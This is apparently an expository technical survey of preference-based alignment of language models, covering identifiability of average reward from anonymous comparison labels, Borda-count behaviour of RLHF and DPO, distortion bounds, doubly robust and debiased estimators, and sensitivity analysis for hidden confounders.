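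The simplest of the three proofs starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by $\gamma$, and adds people who are indifferent between all answers until the original members make up $1/\gamma$ of the total. This leaves the average rewards unchanged, so the method must still succeed with the same number of comparisons. But if everyone originally favoured A by 1 unit and $\gamma$ is 1,000, then one person in a thousand now favours A by 1,000 units, and A wins only 50.05% of comparisons. As $\gamma$ grows, the log becomes indistinguishable from coin tosses, whichever ranking the original population had. Given coin tosses, the method would therefore have to output each of the $m!$ rankings of $m$ answers with a probability above $1/m!$, and those probabilities would add up to more than 1.

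The proof relies on a few people having extremely strong preferences. A developer who assumes a limit on how strong anyone's preference can be can draw stronger conclusions. The table shows the possible range of the average gap, calculated from the logistic function, when A wins 60% of comparisons.

| Largest gap anyone may have | How often that person picks their favourite | Lowest average gap in A's favour | Highest average gap in A's favour |
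|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.00 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 99.995% | −1.89 | 4.59 |

This is a small example of partial identification. With a cap below about 4, A must be better on average, and with a higher cap either answer could be better. The log doesn't contain enough information to set the cap, because that would require distinguishing people who choose B 98% of the time from people who choose it 99.995% of the time, with only one label from each person.

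Anonymous labels also hide how persistent a disagreement is. If 60% of labels favour A, each annotator could be choosing A 60% of the time, or a fixed 60% of annotators could always be choosing A. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous binary labels determine the share but not the amount of persistent disagreement, which repeated labels from the same annotator would reveal. Shirali and colleagues similarly conclude that no estimator that minimises a sum of losses over the data, as most practical ones do, can recover the variance of reward gaps across types from anonymous labels.

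### Training follows the Borda count

The log does determine how often each answer wins. The paper that introduced *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that standard reward-model training ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers that answer to another one from the data.

The reason lies in the fitting. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each answer's score $\hat r(a)$ is zero. If every pair is equally common, this means

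$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b).$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for $a$ when it meets each rival once, and the right side is the number people give it. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so the answers that win most often get the highest scores. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit reward ranks answers in the same order.

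Often this does no harm. If everyone belongs to one type, the Borda order is the reward order. It also matches the order of average rewards when people's deviations from the average have the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers. The two orders can differ when people disagree more about some answers than about others.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types.

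| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

When people compare the medium summary with the short one, types 1 and 3 pick medium 73% of the time and type 2 picks it 5% of the time. Medium therefore wins 50.3% of these comparisons and, by symmetry, the same share against the long summary. Short and long tie with each other, so medium has the highest Borda count even though its average reward is the lowest of the three.

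The fitted reward scores medium summaries 0.013 above the other lengths, although their true average reward is 0.33 lower. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each length equally often, training to the exact optimum raises the probability of a medium summary from 33% to 36%. Training on the true averages would have cut it to 2%. As the penalty weakens toward zero, the trained policy moves entirely to medium summaries and loses a quarter of the achievable average reward.

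The Borda count also depends on which answers the developers chose to compare. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, type A gives three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward. If the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers, DPO ranks the second above the first, but at 4% DPO reverses that order.

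To see how common such reversals are, they estimated the rewards of different political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating the response options as answers. Changing how often each option appears in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. In half of the sensitive cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. About four in five rankings stayed the same however the options were sampled, but the analysis covers only disagreement between broad political groups.

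Their language-model experiment also suggests that anonymous labels reduce accuracy moderately. They relabelled HH-RLHF using three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and DPO agreed on 67.4%. They then trained only on pairs that all three types labelled the same way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a unanimous verdict favours $y_2$ is the logistic function of the sum of the types' reward gaps, so this data reveals the average. Agreement rose to 93.9% for the reward model and 71.7% for DPO. A developer needs to know each annotator's type to do this, and the gain of about four points was measured only with simulated preferences about length.

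### An early attempt to model disagreement

Distributional preference learning, published in 2023, replaced the single score for each answer with a distribution of scores. In its simpler version, each answer $a$ has a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $s(a)$, and the chance that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A second, categorical version spreads probability over a fixed grid of possible scores. Developers can then rank answers by a low quantile of the distribution, which counts against answers that people disagree about.

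In the jailbreak test on pooled HH-RLHF labels, an ordinary scoring function preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The categorical version did so 32.1% of the time when it ranked answers by their mean, but only 13.4% when it ranked them by their 1% quantile. Modelling the spread did not help by itself, so the improvement came from caution about disputed answers. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard function. The method also detected the hidden objective. The answers explained 53% of the variation in the simpler version's scores on the pooled data, compared with 89% on helpfulness data alone and 77% on harmlessness data alone. The test covered only scoring functions, not chatbots trained on them.

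*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) qualifies this idea by proving that comparisons alone cannot determine both the mean and the standard deviation functions in such a model. For example, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the formula's predictions the same. The paper's remedy is to collect data on how likely each answer is to clear two fixed thresholds.

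The formula also treats the scores of $a$ and $b$ as independent draws, as if different people had judged the two answers. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that this loses track of who likes what. Suppose two answers are each worth 1 to half the population and 0 to the rest. A policy that alternates between them gives half the population nothing if the same people like both answers, but gives everyone 0.5 on average if opposite halves like them. Each answer has the same score distribution in both cases. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead keep a set of reward functions, each chosen to satisfy a different group of mutually compatible comparisons. They consider the lost identity harmless when fine-tuning scores each answer separately, but it matters to a developer who wants to know how the worst-off type fares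 under the whole policy.

### Distortion

How much average reward can a developer lose by having only anonymous comparisons? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a concept from voting theory. They scale every person's rewards to lie between 0 and 1. A person then prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $u$ is that person's reward. Here, and until the end of the next subsection, $\beta$ is the sharpness of people's choices and not the KL penalty. The distortion of a training method is the ratio

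$$\frac{\text{average reward of the best policy}}{\text{average reward of the trained policy}}$$

in the worst possible population, with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that the method always secures at least half of what was achievable.

If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

At $\beta=4.6$, people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, and the bound is about 2.35, so the best available guarantee is 43% of the achievable average. The bound is 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and about 5 at $\beta=10$. People who choose less consistently are more informative here, provided there are enough of them, because their choice probabilities vary almost in proportion to their reward gaps.

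A small example shows where the loss comes from. Let $\beta=4.6$ and suppose one of many answers is special. For 18.7% of people, the special answer is worth 1 and all others are worth 0. For everyone else, the special answer is worth 0 and all others are worth 0.1. The first group nearly always picks the special answer and the rest pick it 39% of the time, so it wins exactly half its comparisons. The other answers also tie with each other. Every label is therefore equally likely to go either way, and no method can find the special answer except by luck. Its average reward is 0.187, while every other answer averages 0.081, a ratio of 2.3. The ratio rises to 2.35 if the majority's preference is made still weaker and the first group is made smaller to preserve the ties.

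The matching upper bound comes from fitting straight lines around the logistic curve. For positive reward gaps the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope $L=1/4$. For negative gaps down to $-\beta$ it lies below the chord that joins the curve's points at $-\beta$ and 0, which has slope $\ell=(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$. Since rewards are never negative and $L\ge\ell$, both cases give

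$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\big(L\,\bar u(x)-\ell\,\bar u(y)\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over people. The right side is linear, so it also holds for policies that mix answers.

This inequality gives a guarantee for any method whose policy never loses a majority contest, such as Nash learning from human feedback. That method trains a policy as if in a game where two players each pick a policy and try to give the answer people prefer. At the equilibrium, the trained policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every policy the other player could choose, including the one with the highest average reward. If $y$ is that highest-reward policy and $x$ is the Nash policy, the left side is at least zero, so the highest average reward is at most $L/\ell$ times the Nash policy's. This ratio equals the lower bound.

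| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least 2.35 at $\beta=4.6$ | at least 2.35 at $\beta=4.6$ |
| Nash learning | exactly 2.35 | exactly 2.35 |
| RLHF and DPO | between about 3.15 and 5.5; for large $\beta$, at least about $\beta$ and at most of order $\beta^2$ | grows at least exponentially with $\beta$; no bound at all for some ways of pairing answers |

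With a KL limit, the comparison is with the best policy that stays within the same limit of the reference. Developers usually apply a penalty instead of a fixed limit, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also explains that the Nash guarantee still holds with a penalty.

Nash learning can miss the best average reward even though its worst-case guarantee is optimal. In the summary example, the medium summary wins a majority against both alternatives, so Nash learning also chooses it and loses the same quarter of the average reward. The figure of 2.35 also depends on the assumption that an answer with a reward of 0 has no value. Adding 1 to every reward in the coin-toss population leaves everyone's choices unchanged but lowers the ratio from 2.3 to 1.1.

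### How a KL limit can make RLHF much worse

The exponential lower bound comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the policy can give. Gölz and colleagues construct it with three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Most people value them at $1/\beta$, 0 and 1, while a tiny minority values them at 0, 1 and 0. Nearly every comparison in the data involves $c$, but the reference policy almost never gives it and splits almost all its probability evenly between $a$ and $b$.

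With $\beta=4.6$ and a minority of 3.5%, $b$ wins 4.4% of its comparisons against $c$, mostly because of the minority, while $a$ wins 4.3%. RLHF therefore scores $b$ slightly above $a$. Answer $a$ would win 71% of direct comparisons with $b$, but these are too rare to affect the fit. Without a KL limit, this ranking would not matter because RLHF would move to $c$, the best answer. A limit of $\log 2$ lets the policy move all its weight to $a$ or $b$, but not to $c$, so RLHF chooses $b$, with an average reward of 0.035, over $a$, with 0.21.

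That is a sixfold loss. At $\beta=10$, the same construction works with a minority of 0.02% and produces a loss of about 500-fold. Nash learning avoids this loss because the opposing player, under the same KL limit, can respond by playing $a$.

The example assumes that developers mainly collect comparisons of answers their model would hardly ever give, which might happen when they reuse a dataset built from other models' answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF's distortion grows exponentially when the compared answers come from the reference policy itself. Their result is a good reason to compare answers that the policy might choose between, but it isn't evidence that ordinary RLHF loses this much.

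### Which target?

All these losses are measured in average reward, which not everyone would choose as the target. The case for it is that a developer who wants the greatest total benefit has to add up people's rewards, which is how *The Sign Estimator* (2025) derives its learning target. An average also gives weight to strong minority interests. The paper on distributional preference learning gives the example of an assistant for college applicants, most of whom are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. A majority vote would remove the grant information, even though a few applicants badly need it.

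The same property is a risk when the strong preferences are objectionable, and the paper warns that catering to the most extreme users could be dangerous. In the split population from the start of this section, a tenth of people overrule everyone else. That would probably seem right if they were avoiding serious harm and wrong if they were pursuing an obsession, but the reward numbers are the same in both cases.

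A developer might instead want to maximise the reward of the worst-off type, as MaxMin-RLHF and, in a different form, group-robust training aim to do. Or they might want the answer that most people prefer in each direct comparison. The medium summary meets both goals. It gives every type a reward of 1, whereas each rival gives two types a reward of 0, and two of the three types prefer it to each rival. The result that Shirali and colleagues present as a failure of DPO is therefore a failure only by the standard of average reward.

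Strategic behaviour complicates the choice because people can gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. In the summary example, Type 1 members who report honestly pick the long summary over the medium one 95% of the time and over the short one 98% of the time. If they picked the long summary every time, it would have the highest Borda count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats resistance to such manipulation, limits on harm and the highest average as different objectives over one set of possible outcomes, which makes the choice between them explicit.

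Averages can also hide losses to particular groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends distortion to groups of users, which may overlap. Learning a separate policy for each combination of memberships in $K$ groups could require solving up to $2^K$ training problems, each with only a fraction of the data.

### Is a weighted average the only well-defined aggregate?

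An argument by Shirali and colleagues would rule out the worst-off target on technical grounds. Suppose a developer knows exactly how each type chooses. Choices depend only on reward gaps, so adding a constant to all of one type's rewards has no observable effect. Let $f$ be a rule that combines the types' rewards for an answer into one number. If $f$ is well defined, its ranking of the answers must stay the same whatever constants are added, even if they differ between types.

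Write $\mathbf v$ and $\mathbf w$ for the lists of the types' rewards for two answers, and $\mathbf k$ for the list of constants. Shirali and colleagues' proof takes the requirement to mean that the gap between the two combined numbers depends only on $\mathbf v-\mathbf w$, whatever the constants are. Some function $\psi$ then satisfies

$$\psi(\mathbf v-\mathbf w)=f(\mathbf v+\mathbf k)-f(\mathbf w+\mathbf k).$$

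With $\mathbf k=-\mathbf w$, the right side becomes $f(\mathbf v-\mathbf w)-f(\mathbf 0)$, so $\psi$ is $f$ minus a constant, and therefore $\psi(\mathbf v+\mathbf w)=\psi(\mathbf v)+\psi(\mathbf w)$. Every continuous function with this property is linear, so $f$ must be affine, a weighted sum plus a constant. The plain average is then the natural choice, because any other weights would treat people unequally.

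In the summary example, adding 5 to each of type 3's rewards changes nobody's choices. But it changes the best policy for the worst-off type from always giving a medium summary to alternating between short and long, which now gives the three types rewards of 2, 2 and 5.

The proof has a small gap, because preserving a ranking does not require preserving differences. For example, the exponential of a weighted sum ranks answers exactly as the sum does, but it isn't affine. The argument therefore establishes a weighted sum only up to an increasing transformation. That is enough to rank answers but not to determine a policy with a KL penalty, because that policy also depends on the size of the rewards.

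More importantly, the argument assumes data on each type's choices, which anonymous logs lack. If a target is well defined only when it can be computed from the anonymous data, then by Proposition 5.1 the average is not well defined either, though the Borda count and the pairwise majority are.

It also assumes that one unit of reward means the same for everybody, even if the constants differ between types. More consistent choices are therefore taken to show stronger preferences, but the minority in the split population may just be decisive people. If their true gap is a third of what their choices suggest, the average favours A by 0.29 instead of B by 0.38. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each annotator a separate multiplier on reward differences and interprets it as reliability. It therefore treats inconsistent choices as a sign of carelessness, whereas Shirali and colleagues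 would treat them as a sign of a mild preference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that any rewards can fit the same comparison probabilities if each pair may have its own default, a pull towards one answer that is unrelated to reward.

The argument for averages fails without a common scale. Suppose each type's rewards could be multiplied by an unknown positive number as well as shifted. Whenever two types with positive weight disagree about a pair of answers, rescaling one type's rewards can reverse which answer has the higher weighted sum. Only weighted sums that give all the weight to a single type keep the same ranking under every rescaling.

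Finally, the argument covers only rules that use one answer's rewards at a time. Shirali and colleagues note that the proposition does not apply to the Borda count for this reason. It also does not apply to rules about the worst-off type that measure each type's gain over the reference policy, or its regret against its own favourite, because the unknown constant cancels in the subtraction. The proposition excludes comparing the types' absolute levels of reward, which concern for the worst-off does not require. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregate a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

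These alternatives can still lead to different policies. If the reference policy gives each summary length equally often, no policy makes all three types better off, so maximising the smallest gain means leaving the model as it is. Minimising the largest regret means alternating between short and long summaries, which gives type 3 nothing.

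## Estimators that tolerate one wrong model

An estimate of the quantity a developer wants to maximise usually depends on a fitted model that may be wrong. Statisticians often protect against this by building the estimate from two models, so that it converges to the right value if either model is correct. This property, called double robustness, comes from work on missing data and medical treatments, where one model predicts how patients fare and the other predicts which patients get the treatment.

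Double robustness is easily confused with distributionally robust optimisation because the names are similar, and Liu and colleagues discuss the two together. Distributionally robust optimisation, as Wang and colleagues describe it, evaluates a policy under the worst plausible reward model in an uncertainty set around the learned one. Double robustness is a property of a single estimate. It uses no uncertainty set and guarantees nothing when both models are wrong.

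### A win rate in three steps

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a policy's win rate, the chance that a person prefers its answer to one from the reference policy. Here $g(y_1,y_2)$ is the share of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ on a given prompt. Both answers in every logged pair come from the reference policy, and the label $L$ is again 1 if the judge picked $y_1$.

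To get the simplest estimate, the developer fits a preference model $\hat g$, draws answers from the new policy $\pi$, and averages the predicted chance that they beat the logged answers. The estimate is wrong if $\hat g$ is wrong.

Another approach needs no preference model. The developer counts the wins of the logged answers, but gives each answer the weight

$$\hat w(y_1)=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}.$$

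If the new policy gives an answer five times as often as the reference policy, that answer gets five times the weight. This weighting works only if $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is right, and a developer may have to estimate it when the logged answers came from another model or a mixture of models.

The doubly robust estimate starts from the prediction and uses the weights to correct it:

$$\hat p(\pi)=\text{average over the log of }\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_2)\big]+\hat w(y_1)\big[L-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big]\Big\}.$$

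The last bracket contains the preference model's error on a pair that somebody judged. Xu and colleagues use each pair in both orders, which reduces the noise without changing the average.

### Why the two errors multiply

Let $w$ be the true weight. For a given pair, $L$ averages $g$, so the correction averages $\mathbb{E}[\hat w\,(g-\hat g)]$. The prediction is off by $\mathbb{E}[w\,(\hat g-g)]$, because averaging over the new policy's answers is the same as averaging over logged answers with weight $w$. Adding the two gives

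$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat w(y_1)-w(y_1)\big)\big(g(y_1,y_2)-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big].$$

If either bracket is always zero, the bias is zero.

In the earlier example of a technical prompt, 73% of judges preferred a jargon-heavy answer to a plain one. If the reference policy gives the jargon-heavy answer 20% of the time, a new policy that always gives it ties in those cases and wins 73% of the time in the rest, so its win rate is $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.73=68.4\%$.

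If the preference model wrongly puts the 73% at 40%, the prediction alone is $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.4=42\%$, which makes the new policy look worse than the old one. Out of 1,000 logged pairs, about 160 have the jargon-heavy answer first and the plain one second. The jargon-heavy answer wins about 116.8 of these, 52.8 more than the predicted 64. Each pair has a weight of $1/0.2=5$, so the correction adds $5\times52.8/1000=26.4$ points and brings the estimate back to 68.4%.

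| Preference model | Assumed reference probability of jargon | Prediction alone | Weighting alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (73%) | Right (20%) | 68.4% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Wrong (40%) | Right (20%) | 42.0% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Right (73%) | Wrong (40%) | 68.4% | 34.2% | 68.4% |
| Wrong (40%) | Wrong (40%) | 42.0% | 34.2% | 55.2% |

With both models wrong, the weights are half what they should be, so the correction removes only half of the prediction's error.

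### Doubly robust preference optimisation

Doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO) chooses the policy that maximises this estimate minus the usual KL penalty. Xu and colleagues bound how far its win rate falls short of the best in the policy class. With $n$ comparisons and a class of complexity $v$, the shortfall is at most of order

$$\beta+\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}+\frac{v}{n}+\Big\|\frac{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big\|\,\|\hat g-g\|.$$

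As $n$ grows and $\beta$ shrinks, the shortfall vanishes if either model is correct. The proof works without the Bradley–Terry model but requires independent comparisons, models fitted on separate data, and coverage, which means that no policy in the class gives any answer more than a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference policy. The bound on the product term grows in proportion to that multiple, so a policy that differs greatly from the reference can magnify even a small product of errors.

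For a fixed policy, the estimate also reaches the lowest possible variance in large samples if both models' errors shrink and the product of those errors shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Errors that each shrink like $n^{-0.3}$ meet this condition, even though each alone shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

However, the target is still a win rate. Maximising it means ranking answers by their Borda count, with each rival weighted by how often the reference policy gives it. In the example with three summary lengths, even a perfect estimate would favour the medium-length summary, which has the lowest average reward.

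This problem disappears if everyone shares one reward function and the Bradley–Terry model holds, so Xu and colleagues can compare the methods by expected reward under those assumptions. Their bound for RLHF with PPO contains the error in the reward model, their bound for DPO contains the error in the reference policy, and their bound for DRPO contains only the product of the two errors. If both errors are 0.1, the product is 0.01, though the bounds have different constants. Xu and colleagues also describe settings in which PPO's loss is proportional to the reward error, and settings in which DPO never recovers from a wrong reference policy. These examples are needed because upper bounds alone would not prove that PPO and DPO do worse.

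The comparison assumes that the best policy belongs to the class being trained. The DPO result also requires every answer to have at least some fixed probability, which is implausible for long text.

### Tests of DRPO

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimator on continuations of film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. They made the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and made the reference policy wrong by using the model from before fine-tuning. With a 125-million-parameter model, the error was much larger when both were wrong, and it hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons.

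The results with a 7-billion-parameter model fit the theory less well. At 3,000 comparisons, the mean squared error was 0.0004 with both models right, 0.0084 with a wrong reference policy, 0.0166 with a wrong preference model and 0.0460 with both wrong. One wrong model was clearly better than two. But with only the preference model wrong, the error should in theory approach zero, and it had almost stopped falling, from 0.0168 at 2,000 comparisons to 0.0166 at 3,000. That is equivalent to about 13 percentage points of win rate. The likely cause is a cap of 100 on the weights, which limits noise but makes the largest weights wrong.

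In training, the weight was capped at only 2.5, and the theorems do not cover this capping. In the jargon example with the wrong preference model, the cap would cut the weight from 5 to 2.5 and return the estimate to 55.2%, even with the right reference policy.

DRPO still did well as a training method. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, using a reference policy that was somewhat wrong because it was trained on a filtered part of the data. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DRPO's summaries beat those of seven DPO variants between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time. The 98.5% was against identity preference optimisation (IPO), which has the same target as DRPO. That margin is probably partly due to the default settings that Xu and colleagues used for the DPO variants.

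On HH-RLHF, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DRPO won 57% of comparisons with PPO when both used the same Bradley–Terry reward model, and roughly tied with DPO. DRPO did better with a general preference model, which can represent cyclic preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions from outside the training data, this version beat the starting model about 85% of the time, while Dr. DPO, a distributionally robust variant of DPO, beat it 91% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest the gap is due to label noise in HH-RLHF, which Dr. DPO allows for and their preference model does not.

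### Less noise around the same target

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use a similar correction for a more modest purpose. Their variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO) keeps the ordinary reward model, or DPO's implicit one, and adds a more flexible auxiliary preference model. The reward model then minimises

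$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logged pairs, human labels}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{logged pairs, auxiliary labels}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{fresh pairs, auxiliary labels}},$$

where the fresh pairs come from the reference policy. If that policy is right, the last two terms cancel on average, however bad the auxiliary model is. The reward model therefore converges to the same fit as in ordinary training.

VRPO reduces the noise in the fitted reward model. The best fit of a misspecified model depends on which pairs are in the data, so it varies from sample to sample. With a good auxiliary model, fresh pairs average out this variation, and they need no human labels. A correctly specified model has the same best fit on every pair, so in large samples there is no such variation to remove. VRPO therefore helps when the reward model is wrong, but it does not make the model less wrong. In the regret bound, the loss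 from misspecification is the same with and without VRPO, and only a variance term that shrinks like $1/n$ gets smaller.

VRPO is doubly robust only if the reward model and the assumed link from rewards to choices are both correct. If either is wrong, a wrong reference policy supplies the wrong mixture of fresh pairs and shifts the best fit. The main regret result also assumes that the best fit to the preferences earns the highest true reward in its class. Ye and colleagues call this assumption restrictive, and it fails in the three-answer example where DPO lowered the true reward. Without it, they prove only that VRPO has a lower upper bound on regret.

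On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's 78% to 81% of the time, depending on how randomly the models sampled, and to Dr. DPO's 53% to 64% of the time. Unlike DPO, VRPO used the hinge loss, but that does not explain the gain, because DPO with the hinge loss lost to ordinary DPO. VRPO's advantage was smaller on TL;DR, where the reference policy was wrong.

### Correcting an AI judge with a small human sample

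Developers increasingly use language models to label most comparisons, because human labels are expensive. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer summary in 70% of pairs in a large set. On a small sample that people also label, the judge picks the longer summary 70% of the time, but people pick it only 55% of the time. Subtracting the 15-point difference from the large-set figure gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

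Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build this subtraction into training. Their debiased DPO (DB-DPO) computes the DPO loss on $N$ AI-labelled pairs, then corrects it with $n$ pairs that have both a human label $L$ and an AI label $\hat L$:

$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{AI pairs}}\ell_\pi(\hat L)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{human pairs}}w\,\big[\ell_\pi(\hat L)-\ell_\pi(L)\big].$$

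The weight $w$ adjusts for any difference between the models that wrote the answers in the two sets. Both sets must have the same distribution of prompts. An error in $w$ matters only where the judge and the people disagree, so this bound also contains a product of errors. DB-DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry model.

Debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO) does not. It is close to the three-step estimate above, with the AI judge as the preference model. For a fixed policy, a version of the estimate has the lowest possible variance in large samples if, among other conditions, the judge's errors vanish. Xia and colleagues do not claim this for training.

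They tested the methods with deliberately biased judges. Reliable labels covered 20% of the data. These labels came from a sentiment classifier in the first task below and from Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, in the other two, so the tests used no new human judgements. The table gives win rates against the starting model for sentiment, and against answers from the datasets for summaries and dialogue.

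| Task | DPO on mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO with reliable labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

DB-DPO closed between 29% and 55% of the gap. The dialogue gain is uncertain because each dialogue figure has a margin of error of 1.9 points, before counting differences between training runs. DIPO beat its baseline on summaries by 4 points when Haiku was the judge, but not when the judge was GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model not used in training. A variant with an extra term for the reliable labels did better, but that term also halves the effective KL penalty, which may explain some of the improvement.

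The main comparisons omit a policy trained on the reliable fifth alone, which matters because the AI judges were poor. For a simple preference share near 50%, human labels alone give a variance of about $0.25/n$. The correction's variance is at most $\nu/n$, where $\nu$ is how often the judge disagrees with people. A judge that disagrees 10% of the time therefore clearly helps. The judges in these experiments disagreed 33% to 37% of the time, and at that rate the corrected share can be noisier than the human labels alone.

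### What a hidden confounder does to these estimates

All of these methods assume that the recorded variables account for how pairs reached the people who judged them. This is a form of unconfoundedness, and the algebra above relied on it when it let $L$ average $g$. If an unmeasured confounder violates this assumption, any of these estimates can converge to the wrong value.

In the jargon example, 73% is the rate at which the log's mostly expert judges prefer the jargon-heavy answer, but only 45% of all users prefer it. If the developer wants to serve all users, the policy that always gives the jargon-heavy answer has a true win rate of $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.45=46\%$. A developer who knows the reference policy exactly, and whose preference model fits the log perfectly, still estimates 68.4%. The bias formula gives zero because its $g$ is the log's 73%.

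The correction can even make an accurate prediction worse. If the developer has a preference model from elsewhere that correctly puts the share at 45%, the prediction alone gives the correct value, 46%. But the logged labels favour jargon by 28 points more than the model predicts, so the correction adds $0.8\times28=22.4$ points and the estimate is again 68.4%.

VRPO would fit the same 73% with less noise. DB-DPO and DIPO would pull even an accurate AI judge's estimate towards 73% if the human sample had the same surplus of experts. If the human judges were instead assigned at random from all users, the same correction would pull a biased AI judge's estimate towards 45%, so it is worth randomising a small human sample even when the confounding in the rest of the data can't be corrected. A developer who has only the confounded log must rely on sensitivity analysis.

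## Bounding the effect of a hidden confounder

Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on how strong a hidden confounder could be, then works out which conclusions still hold for any confounder within that limit.

Suppose half the users of an assistant judge answers A and B, and 60% of those judges prefer A, which is 30% of all users. Nobody knows what the other half think. If none of them would prefer A, its share among all users is 30%, and if all of them would, it is 80%. The data alone can't narrow this range, so we can't tell from them which answer most users prefer.

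### The marginal sensitivity model

The usual way to narrow the range is the marginal sensitivity model, which Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, credit to a 2006 paper by Tan. Let $e$ be the recorded chance that a user judges this pair, here one half, and let $e(u)$ be the chance for users with hidden characteristics $u$. The model assumes that, for every $u$,

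$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\;\le\;\frac{e(u)/(1-e(u))}{e/(1-e)}\;\le\;\Lambda.$$

It also assumes that among users with the same $u$, those who judge the pair have the same preferences as those who don't. The sensitivity parameter $\Lambda$ therefore caps how far hidden characteristics can raise or lower a user's odds of being in the data. At $\Lambda=1$ they have no effect on those odds, which is unconfoundedness. At $\Lambda=2$, the chance of judging this pair can be as low as one third for some kinds of user and as high as two thirds for others.

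A judge whose kind takes part with chance $e(u)$ stands for $1/e(u)$ users. This number is the judge's inverse-probability weight. It equals 1 plus the inverse of the odds, so the cap on the odds becomes a pair of limits on the weight:

$$1+\frac{1}{\Lambda}\cdot\frac{1-e}{e}\;\le\;\frac{1}{e(u)}\;\le\;1+\Lambda\cdot\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

In the example, an analysis that ignores confounding gives every judge a weight of 2. With $\Lambda=2$, each weight can lie anywhere from 1.5 to 3.

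The weights must also average 2, because the 1,000 judges represent all 2,000 users. A's share is lowest when each of its 600 supporters has the minimum weight of 1.5, so that together they represent 900 users. The 400 judges who prefer B then represent the other 1,100, or 2.75 each, which is within the limit. A's share is $900/2000=45\%$. A's share is highest when B's 400 supporters have the minimum weight and represent 600 users, which leaves 1,400 for A, or 70%.

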